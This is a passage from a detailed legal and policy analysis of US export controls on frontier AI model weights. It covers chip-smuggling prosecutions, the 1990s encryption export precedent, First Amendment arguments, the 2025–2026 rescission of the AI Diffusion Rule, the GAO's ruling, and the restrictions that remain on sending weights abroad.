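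A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They alleged that the group had used a Florida company, which claimed to deal in real estate, to export 400 Nvidia A100 chips. They also said investigators had stopped two later shipments.

The largest alleged scheme also suggests how an inspection can fail. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to the indictment, the defendants arranged for thousands of dummy servers to stand in for the real ones during inspections. A data center operator hiding an extra copy of a model's weights wouldn't need dummies, because inspectors would still find the authorized copy in place.

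These cases show that investigators can uncover large smuggling networks, but give little indication of how many they miss. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the $160 million in Operation Gatekeeper would pay for about 5,000 chips. Even the low end of the report's very uncertain estimate is about twice that number.

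Investigators in the chip cases could also check shipping papers, search warehouses and trace payments from buyers. An employee who steals weights for a foreign government may leave no such evidence. However, very few companies held covered weights, while chips pass through many distributors and resellers, so BIS would have had fewer places to watch.

BIS has a small staff for this work. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, with one responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. Its budget for all its work on controlled goods and technology was about $191 million that year, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. An undated Washington Trade & Tariff Letter article, *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, reports objections from both parties to proposed cuts.

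BIS's responsibilities have also grown. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes new controls that cover remote use of computing power at some foreign data centers. Investigators will have to find out who is using a chip as well as where it is, which involves some of the same problems as tracing weights.

BIS now seems to rely more on punishment and less on advice. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also describes a Commerce Department that emphasizes enforcement and engages less with industry. This approach would have suited the weight control poorly, because large fines might have deterred violations, but companies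 also needed BIS's help to find out which models and transfers the control covered.

### Compliance without detection

The case for the control doesn't depend on BIS catching many violations. Few developers had trained a model above the threshold. Even the roughly 30 such models that Epoch AI projected for the start of 2027 would probably have come from a small number of companies, so BIS could have called each company and asked where its weights were.

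These developers also had good reasons to comply. A large lab has lawyers, investors and government customers, and it depends on partners that need export licenses for chips. To conceal a transfer, it would probably have needed engineers, managers and a cloud provider to stay silent. The penalty for lying could have been worse than doing without one foreign customer.

Developers wanted to guard their weights even without the rule, because a competitor with a copy could offer the same model without paying to train it. BIS likewise observed that developers held their most advanced closed models closely. It listed only three kinds of actors that could use a closed model's capabilities: the original developer, those who negotiated with a developer or deployer, and those who had stolen the weights.

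A developer may disable a model for everyone to comply with an export control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The department did not have to catch an unlawful export first. But this was a direct order to one company about two named models, so it is weaker evidence of how companies would have followed a general rule they had to interpret themselves.

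Compliance of this kind would have been most effective at preventing open commercial deals. A developer might want to install its model in a foreign bank's data center, or license the weights to a foreign government that does not want to depend on an American API. Such deals are hard to hide because they need contracts, engineers and support. If the control had stopped them, it would have achieved much of what BIS wanted without any prosecutions.

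The control would have done much less about theft. Spies and dishonest employees already risk prison under trade secret and computer crime laws, and one more offense probably wouldn't deter them. A foreign developer that needed no more American chips would also have had less to lose by ignoring the rule. The control was therefore likely to work best on the companies BIS had the least reason to fear. Restricting those companies still had some value, because a lawful buyer of weights could later leak them or lose them to a thief.

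### The precedent of encryption software

The United States had tried to control software exports before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, as a munition, so exporters needed a license from the State Department. The government worried that foreign militaries, terrorists and criminals would use encryption to hide their communications from American intelligence.

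Large companies mostly complied. Netscape offered a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a version with 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message protected by a 40-bit key, using idle computers. The control changed what American companies sold, as its supporters intended, but it also gave foreign customers a reason to buy from non-American companies.

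The government had less success against people who shared software. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then people around the world were using PGP, and a prosecution could not have reversed its spread.

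Printed books offered another way around the export control on encryption software. MIT Press published PGP's source code, the version of a program that people write and read, in a book of about 900 pages. People abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. This would not work for a frontier model. Printing a trillion weights at five digits each, with 3,000 characters on a page, would take about 1.7 billion pages. Their size makes weights much easier to contain than encryption software, which could fit on a floppy disk.

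Two professors challenged the earlier export control on encryption software in court. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, was still a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he would need a license, and he sued in 1995. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, holding that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. The ruling is not binding precedent because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case.

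Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit decided in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the lower court, partly because the government had just changed the rules, and did not strike down the export control on encryption.

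The government had been loosening those rules for years. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, and in January 2000 BIS's predecessor allowed exports of most consumer encryption products after a single review. Anyone could post publicly available source code after notifying the government. The lawsuits, pressure from American companies and the growing supply of encryption from abroad all contributed to the change. Foreign supply would also have threatened the weight control, although a frontier model takes far more money and computing to reproduce than an encryption program.

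### Whether weights are protected speech

The encryption cases do not settle whether weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the answer unclear but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections regardless.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Programmers write source code and other programmers read it, which was central to the Sixth Circuit's reasoning. An algorithm produces weights, and nobody can read a trillion numbers to learn what a developer thinks. Weights are closer to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and the Ninth Circuit panel expressly limited its ruling to source code. The government could also argue that it controls weights because of what they do, as President Clinton argued about encryption software in his 1996 order.

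There are serious arguments that weights are speech. Researchers study weights to find out how models work, and they share modified weights as part of their results. A developer's training choices also influence what a model will say, so weights might resemble a recording that needs a machine to play it. Even if a court accepted these arguments, the control could have survived. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court recognized computer code as speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

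Limiting the control to unpublished weights made it easier to defend. The government had obstructed Bernstein and Junger when they wanted to publish, but the 2025 rule left developers free to do so. BIS confirmed this in its conditions for validated end users, which said that nothing in them should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A lab that wanted to sell a secret copy to one foreign customer would have had a much weaker censorship claim than Bernstein or Junger.

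Limiting the rule to unpublished weights did not completely remove the First Amendment problem, because the amendment protects private communication too. An American researcher who wanted to study a dangerous capability with a colleague in Brazil would have needed a license to send the colleague covered weights privately, but not to publish them. BIS could defend this difference as respect for public debate, but it encouraged publication, which was less secure. A court might also have asked whether a rule that allowed anyone to publish a dangerous model served national security.

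If a court had treated weights as speech, the licensing procedure could have become the control's main weakness. The Ninth Circuit panel objected that officials had too much discretion over encryption licenses, that some decisions had no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get a court to review a refusal. BIS's procedures have similar features today. BIS normally has to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the president has no deadline. Congress also exempted export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review, though a company could still bring a constitutional claim. Firm deadlines, clear grounds for refusal and prompt review by a judge would make a future control on weights easier to defend, even if courts eventually decide that weights are not speech.

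## How the rule was contested, shelved and formally removed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Trump took office, leaving the new administration to decide whether to enforce it. Comments were due by May 15, 2025, the day companies had to start complying. BIS (2025) counted 67 comments but announced the rule's rescission two days before the deadline.

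### Objections to the chip quotas

Most of the public criticism concerned chips. Nvidia, which made most of the chips the rule covered, complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret and that it would restrict technology already found in gaming computers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, said the government had rushed out a major change just before a presidential transition, without meaningful input from industry. Oracle, which rents out chips through its cloud business, warned that the plan would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors.

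Microsoft objected to only part of the rule. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the limits on how many chips companies could install in countries such as Poland and Switzerland. He was willing to keep the security standards for data centers. BIS applied many of the same standards to weights stored abroad, so Microsoft could probably have accepted those conditions too.

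Some AI developers wanted to keep the rule in a modified form. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested keeping the tiers but moving more countries into the top one. In April Anthropic recommended more generous treatment for countries with strong safeguards, a lower limit on the chips that buyers in other countries could get without a license, and more money for enforcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put less emphasis on restriction in Senate committee testimony in May. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), he favored "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", though with some guardrails.

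Foreign governments objected mainly to their place in the ranking. The 18 partners included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. On the day BIS released the rule, the European Commission said it was concerned about the restrictions on the other members and their companies. It argued that the United States would benefit from selling chips to the whole EU without limits. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, criticized his country's exclusion. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised to protect Chinese interests.

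The rule had opponents in Congress as well. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw it. They feared that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones.

### Why the weight control was less controversial

The weight control threatened much less existing business than the chip controls did. Chipmakers already sold large quantities of chips to countries outside the listed destinations, while no publicly known model had passed the threshold when BIS issued the rule. Developers of closed models also earned most of their money from subscriptions and API access, which BIS did not restrict, so those with no plans to send their weights to foreign customers had little reason to oppose the control.

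Governments not on the list also had less to lose from the weight control than from the chip quotas. A Polish bank could have kept using an American model through an API, but it would have needed a license to receive the weights and run the model on its own computers. That requirement mattered if the bank or its government did not want to depend on an American company.

But a stronger European objection was available, which was that the rule would have restricted transfers within the EU's single market. A French developer that trained a covered model on Nvidia chips would have needed the US government's permission to give the weights to a company in Warsaw, and the request would have faced a presumption of denial.

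The senators' worry about Chinese competition arguably applied even more to models than to chips. Chinese chipmakers had trouble producing enough advanced chips for their own market, but a week after BIS released the rule, DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download. A foreign customer who could not get the weights of an American model then had a Chinese alternative. BIS could have replied that it wanted to delay the spread of the strongest models and that R1 was still some months behind them, but this would not have helped an American company that lost the customer.

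Later summaries often blurred the difference between the two sets of objections. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025), written by lawyers at Wiley, lists the weight control as one part of the rule and reports considerable pushback against the whole rule from US allies and American AI companies. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* describes a more divided industry, with some leaders praising the restrictions on the spread of cutting-edge AI to US adversaries. Neither summary is good evidence that companies opposed the weight control in particular.

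In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, Gayed (2026) calls the attempt to police weights around the world central planning, and says it drove allied governments to negotiate with hardware suppliers outside the United States. This argument has some logic, because the rule made weights trained on US-controlled chips subject to US law, which gave foreign developers a reason to prefer other chips. However, in early 2025 nearly all the chips suitable for training a covered model depended on US technology. If any government did look for other suppliers, the chip quotas are a more likely reason.

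### The May 2025 announcement

Nextgov reports that Nvidia welcomed the rescission the week before BIS announced it, saying it would create American jobs and reduce the trade deficit. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, told senators that her company was happy about the decision and wanted simple rules that allies could easily apply.

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two main reasons. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation by burdening companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, added that the administration wanted to share American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. He told BIS enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

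BIS did not mention weights in the release. Its complaint about burdens could apply to them, since developers would have had to do a lot of work to meet the storage conditions and count operations. Its complaint about second-tier countries could also apply, because BIS used the same list of favored destinations for weights as for chips. But these complaints are reasons to simplify the weight control or lengthen the list. They do not address BIS's original argument that a single stolen copy could do permanent damage, and Kessler's aim of keeping technology from adversaries could just as easily support a weight control.

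The guidance that BIS issued with the announcement was all about chips. It covered the use of Huawei's chips, the use of American chips to train and run Chinese models, and ways to keep chips from reaching the wrong buyers. The timing also suggests that chips were the main concern. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (June 2025) noted that the announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates. During the visit, the two governments announced a partnership to build a huge AI campus there, which would reportedly need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The weight control would have been a smaller obstacle, since an American company could already have used License Exception AIA to put its own model in an Emirati data center that met the storage conditions.

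BIS promised a replacement rule but gave no date and did not describe its contents. It also promised to formalize the rescission. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described this as a plan to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but in the version of the release now on its website, BIS promises "a regulation". The second wording is more precise because an agency can announce its intentions in a notice but has to issue another regulation to remove one already in force.

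### Eighteen months in the regulations

BIS did not issue that regulation until November 2026. In the meantime, the license requirement remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. On August 7, 2026, the online version, the eCFR, still showed License Exception AIA, including the paragraph on weights. The website was still being updated, since the government had amended other parts of the same title that day.

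BIS could have removed the weight control in a few pages at any time, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual requirement that agencies propose a change and consider comments before making it. BIS had used the same exemption to issue the AI Diffusion Rule. The government's spring 2025 list of planned regulations included one called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". BIS probably delayed because it wanted to have the replacement ready first, and it eventually put the rescission and the new chip controls in the same document.

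Law firms gave clients different accounts of what remained:

- Kirkland & Ellis said in May 2025 that the rules from before the AI Diffusion Rule continued to apply, and that companies should watch for a replacement. Since BIS had not controlled weights before 2025, this implied that they needed no license under 4E091.
- Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) described a rescission that BIS had only begun, and noted that BIS had given no timeline for the replacement rule.
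- Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* listed the weight control among the changes that BIS had told its staff not to enforce, which is a more limited claim.
- Morrison Foerster warned in June 2025 that BIS had not specifically addressed the weight control, and that it might come back in another form.

Akin and Morrison Foerster described the legal position more carefully, but Kirkland & Ellis's account was closer to what happened in practice, because BIS never enforced the control.

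Giving up enforcement also had a drawback for the government. An article in the National Law Review argued that the rescission reopened a gap that had let Chinese companies train models on rented American chips. The article overstated the rule, describing BIS as presuming that certain cloud services would lead to an unlawful export of a covered model. Red flag 28 only required a cloud provider to ask questions and act on the answers, but even that would have made it harder for a Chinese company to train a model above the threshold with an American provider. BIS left most of the gap open until it issued the new chip controls in November 2026.

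### What a company's lawyers had to weigh

Suppose that in June 2025 an American lab wanted to install a covered model in an Indian bank's data center in Mumbai. The regulation required a license, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. But BIS had said it would not enforce the regulation, so the lab's lawyers would have had to decide how far to rely on that statement.

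Kessler had given an instruction to BIS's enforcement officials, and he or a successor could have withdrawn it at any time. The instruction did not bind the Justice Department, which brings criminal cases. It also did not cover how BIS's licensing officials should handle applications under 4E091, so it was unclear whether the lab could have resolved the problem by applying for a license.

Another difficulty was that the government generally has five years to bring a case under ECRA, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) pointed out. A transfer in June 2025 could therefore lead to a penalty until June 2030. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, so a new administration would have more than a year to take up the case. It might well view the rule differently from its predecessor, as the Trump administration did after replacing the Biden administration.

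The lab would have had good defenses. Prosecutors would have struggled to prove that it willfully broke the law after Kessler, the head of BIS, had publicly promised not to enforce the rule. Courts sometimes protect people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that something was legal. However, Kessler had said only that BIS would not act on unlicensed transfers, and a court could have found that importantly different from saying they were legal. BIS could still have sought a civil penalty, though the announcement would have been a strong argument for a small one or none.

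The bank and its suppliers would also have been at risk under General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to deal with an item if they know that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it. According to Kirkland & Ellis, the prohibited dealings include buying, storing, using, financing and servicing the item. If the lab's transfer was a violation, the bank could have committed another by running the model, and a contractor could have done so by maintaining the server. For a model in daily use, this risk would have lasted as long as the copy existed, and each new violation could have started a new five-year period.

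A lab that ignored the rule could have had trouble with its contracts even if the government did nothing. Companies often promise lenders, customers and buyers that they comply with export laws. A lab that knowingly skipped a license requirement in the published regulations could have had difficulty making that promise without an explanation.

Other transfers were less risky. A lab copying its model to its own data center in London could have followed the terms of License Exception AIA. The storage conditions could have been expensive to meet, so a lab might reasonably have met only those it considered worthwhile and accepted some legal risk on the rest. The cautious way to serve the Indian bank was to offer it API access, perhaps from the lab's own data center in Mumbai.

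A company's decision would also have depended on how far its model was above the threshold. A developer whose model was trained with close to 10^26 operations could have argued both that the control did not apply and that BIS was not enforcing it. If the model was trained with several times that many operations, the developer could have argued only that BIS was not enforcing the control.

### The GAO's decision

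In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked the GAO whether BIS's announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and the GAO before they take effect. Congress can then cancel a rule by passing a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. After that, the agency may not issue a rule in substantially the same form.

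On May 12, 2026, the GAO concluded that one part of the announcement, the instruction not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, met the legal definition of a rule because it already applied to every company the AI Diffusion Rule covered and governed how officials would act in the future. The GAO considered the planned rescission separately and could not yet review it, because the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to carry it out.

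The act exempts agency procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders, so the Commerce Department might have had a better case if the instruction had been purely internal. But according to Pillsbury, the department had said that its action would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". The GAO treated this as confirmation that the instruction affected companies. It found that BIS had in effect suspended the rule's licensing, reporting and compliance requirements.

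An agency can normally choose which violations to pursue. If BIS had reviewed one lab's transfer to Mumbai and decided not to pursue it, that decision would not have been a rule. The GAO objected because BIS had made the decision in advance for everyone and had not sent it to Congress.

The GAO could not order BIS to start enforcing, and the act largely keeps disputes about compliance with it out of court. The GAO's decision mattered more in Congress, where Warren had it printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. The Senate has treated such a printing as the start of the period when members can use a fast procedure to cancel a rule that an agency never submitted. They would still have needed President Trump to sign a resolution against his own administration's policy, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

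The decision made it harder for companies to say that the weight control was already gone. Pillsbury told clients that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that exporters of covered weights in particular should keep checking their transfers against it. It advised companies to assess the risk of each transaction until the government acted, rather than telling them to stop every unlicensed transfer, and acknowledged that they could argue they had relied on BIS's announcement.

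### The formal rescission

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. It stated in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* that the rule "has never been enforced." The table shows the main changes for weights, based on Gayed's list.

| Provision | What it had done | What BIS did |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Identified the weights that the control covered | Removed the entry |
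| Section 742.6(a)(13) | Required a license for every destination | Removed the requirement |
| Section 734.9(l) | Extended US law to weights trained abroad on controlled chips | Removed the provision |
| Section 740.27 | Contained License Exception AIA | Removed the exception and left the section number unused |
| Supplement no. 5 to part 740 | Named the listed destinations | Removed the list |
| Red flag 28 | Told cloud providers when to question customers about covered models | Removed it from the guidance |
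| Section 772.1 | Defined "model weights" | Removed that definition |

Morrison Foerster also reports that BIS removed 4E091 and several license exceptions, which supports the account in the investor newsletter, a less than ideal source for the details of a regulation. Removing 4E091 also ended the separate anti-terrorism control on covered weights, which depended on that entry.

The storage conditions in supplement no. 10 to part 748 no longer apply to weights either. They had applied to a lab's foreign data center through License Exception AIA or the program for validated data centers. Gayed reports that BIS removed both the exception and the program. Labs may still follow the conditions voluntarily, and some of the underlying standards remain mandatory for companies that sell cloud services to the US government.

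BIS kept none of the provisions specific to model weights. The chip provisions it kept still matter to anyone building a data center abroad, but a French developer's model no longer falls under US law merely because it was trained on US-controlled chips.

In its summary of the new regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no separate reason for dropping the weight control. It presented the removal as formalizing the May 2025 announcement, which had not mentioned weights, and explained the new controls on rented computing power at greater length. In its November 15 press release, BIS described only the controls on remote access and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the regulation.

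The weight control therefore seems to have ended mainly because it was part of an unpopular rule about chips. Officials may also have thought that the spread of strong open-weight models had made the control less useful, or that the storage conditions were too burdensome, but they did not say so in the press releases or the summary. They cannot have opposed all controls on models, since the Commerce Department had imposed a license requirement on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

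BIS is accepting comments on the new regulation until January 19, 2027. It asked for comments on "revisions and additions", and a developer or researcher could support the removal of the weight control or propose a better one.

The removal does not automatically excuse earlier transfers. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed the government to prosecute people for violating a wartime price regulation, even though the regulation had since been revoked, because it was in force when they acted. A company that sent covered weights abroad without a license or an exception between May 15, 2025, and November 18, 2026, could face a similar argument. The five-year statute of limitations for a transfer made on the last day of that period would run until November 2031. A case is unlikely, especially now that BIS has stated in a regulation that it never enforced the rule, but a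 company that made such a transfer has good reason to keep its records and a copy of the May 2025 press release.

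## What law still reaches unpublished weights

Since November 19, 2026, an American company has not needed a license to send a model's weights abroad just because it trained the model with more than 10^26 operations. It can now send most weights to most countries without asking the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for permission. But it still has to check who will receive the weights and what they will do with them. The government can also impose a new license requirement on a single company by letter.

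### Classifying weights without ECCN 4E091

The EAR still apply to unpublished weights in the United States and to American-made weights abroad. An item subject to the EAR but not listed on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99, as most consumer goods are. BIS wrote 4E091 specifically for model weights, and no other entry names them, so the weights of a general-purpose model are now most likely EAR99. A company that wants certainty can send BIS a classification request.

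A specialized model might fall under another entry on the control list, which covers technology "required" to develop, produce or use certain items, meaning the part that is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. A general-purpose model that can answer some questions about nuclear engineering probably does not meet that test, but a model that a company trained on its secret designs for controlled chipmaking machines might. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it did not identify any item for which they were required.

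It is also unsettled whether weights are technology or software, which matters for foreign employees in the United States. The EAR treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign national as a deemed export, but not the release of object code. BIS listed 4E091 as technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. A lab could reply that weights are more like object code because only a computer can use them. Few transfers of EAR99 weights need a license, so the question rarely matters for them, but it would matter again if BIS imposed a new control.

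Selling API access does not make a model's weights "published". The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the EAR's exclusion for widely disseminated software. That argument is much weaker for the weights themselves, because API customers never receive them.

### The duties that remain

Several restrictions apply to almost everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items.

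| Restriction | When a company needs a license to send EAR99 weights |
|---|---|
| Embargoes | For nearly any transfer to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or the embargoed regions of Ukraine |
| Listed parties | When a party to the transfer is on the Entity List or a similar list that covers the item |
| Weapons end uses | When the company knows the weights will help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles |
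| Military-intelligence end uses | When the company knows the weights are for a military-intelligence body of China, Russia or another specified country |
| Individual notice | When the government has told the company that it needs one |

A company has to check the separate rules for Russia, Belarus and Syria. It must also keep records of its exports for five years, as it had to under the 2025 rule.

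The EAR separately restrict the activities of "US persons", a term that includes American citizens and companies wherever they are. US persons need a license to support the weapons or military-intelligence uses in the table, even if the items involved are not subject to US law. An American engineer could therefore need a license to help a foreign military-intelligence agency install a model that a French company trained in France.

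"Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company cannot escape having knowledge by deliberately not asking. When a company checks whether a customer is a listed party, it should also check who owns the customer. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but in November it suspended the extension for a year, so a company needs to confirm which version now applies.

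These restrictions do not ban all exports of weights to China. Although China is in Country Group D:5, most EAR99 items can go there without a license. The EAR's broader restriction on military users in China covers only certain items on the control list, so it does not apply to EAR99 weights. An American company could apparently send a frontier model's weights to an ordinary Chinese retailer if it had no reason to suspect a prohibited use and no listed party was involved. BIS would almost certainly have refused to license that export under the 2025 rule.

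Such a sale is unlikely, because the leading closed-model developers guard their weights and some refuse Chinese customers. Anthropic stopped selling its services to Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025. The government would probably also step in if it heard of the sale in time.

### License requirements by letter

BIS can send a company a private "is-informed" letter telling it that particular exports need a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. The letters usually concern specific customers that may be involved in weapons work, and they often precede a public rule.

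The June 12, 2026, letter to Anthropic was much broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license to provide Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. On June 26 he exempted those employees, a list of approved organizations, and those organizations' foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. He ended the requirement for both models on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

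While it lasted, this requirement was stricter than 4E091 in two ways. Lutnick restricted API access, which BIS had not restricted in 2025. He also exempted nobody at first, while BIS had exempted a lab's permanent regular employees of any nationality.

Restricting API access was also the weakest part of the order legally. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes BIS's longstanding position that a company exports software when it sends a copy abroad or offers one for download there, but not when foreign users run the software on an American server. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions that take this position, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The department could argue that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through an API. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the EAR do not treat releasing object code as a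 deemed export, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it with enough work.

A letter about weights would avoid this problem. Sending a weight file to London is an export in the ordinary sense, and Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the regulations settle questions about releasing a file that they leave open for a service anyone can call. The department could therefore use a letter to quickly restore much of the 2025 control for one company.

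The scope of such a letter would still be open to challenge. Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries. That section might justify stopping a transfer to a company with links to Chinese intelligence, but it is harder to see how it justifies stopping one to a lab's own building in London. He also relied on a part of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) is a letter in which four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had first gone through the interagency and public notice process in that part of the act. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the department lifted the requirement a week later, so the case is less likely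 to settle the question.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licenses, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed developers to a June executive order that created a voluntary arrangement for showing frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release. He added that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if companies did not take part. A developer planning a large transfer of weights would be wise to talk to the government first, even though no regulation requires it.

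In 2025 a developer could estimate whether its model exceeded the published threshold. Developers have no similar way to predict an is-informed letter, because the department has published no test for deciding which models are too dangerous to export.

### Controls on training and computing power

When BIS announced the rescission in May 2025, it also issued guidance on AI training, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). It warned that three activities may need a license:

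- Sending advanced chips to a cloud company that will use them to train models for a company based in Macau or a D:5 country.
- Transferring chips already abroad to someone who will use them for such training.
- Providing support or services, as a US person, that may help with such training.

The license requirement applies only if a company knows that the resulting model will serve weapons or military-intelligence purposes. Suppose an American company sells chips to a Malaysian data center that trains models for a Chinese online shop. The company needs a license under this rule if it learns that the shop is building the model for a Chinese intelligence agency, but not merely because the shop is Chinese. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies that train such models on the Entity List, even if they have not broken the law.

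BIS did not mention the sale of finished models in this policy statement, but a company can use a finished model as a starting point for training another. If a US person gave a Chinese military-intelligence contractor a model for that purpose, this could well count as support for training, which the statement covers.

The November 2026 control covers chips for data centers that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or a D:5 country. It applies even without a military purpose. Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means a "total processing performance" (TPP) of more than 12 million. TPP is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold.

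At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The new control therefore reaches customers far too small to train a model that 4E091 would have covered. But in about seven months, the same chips could perform the 5.8 × 10^24 operations used to train Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models of early 2026. A Chinese company could still train a strong model without exceeding the threshold.

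The control also covers chips already abroad. If a data center in Singapore starts serving large Chinese customers after buying its chips, it needs a license at that point. Existing suppliers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. BIS counts computing power across data centers that operate as one network, so a provider cannot avoid the license requirement by dividing a customer's work among several of its buildings. A customer could rent smaller amounts from unconnected providers, but training a single large model that way would be harder.

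The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case. It exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It also now requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. The sender doesn't need this license if it meets reporting requirements and the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

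BIS wrote that the new controls address both training and running advanced models, so they could limit how much a Chinese company uses weights it already has. But the controls apply to chips and computing power, and the company does not need a license just to hold the weights. If an American lab sent a finished model to a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that rented 500 H100s, the new threshold would not apply, and the lab would have to check only the general restrictions on its weights.

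### Three transfers under present law

Suppose an American lab wants to copy a frontier model to its own data center in London. In 2025 it could have used License Exception AIA if the site met the storage conditions. It no longer needs the exception or the yearly security assessment, and it can give most foreign employees there access to the weights without a license. In most cases it can also export the chips for the data center without a license. If it rents the chips from a cloud company, it should ask whether that company serves large Chinese customers, because a license problem could interrupt its supply.

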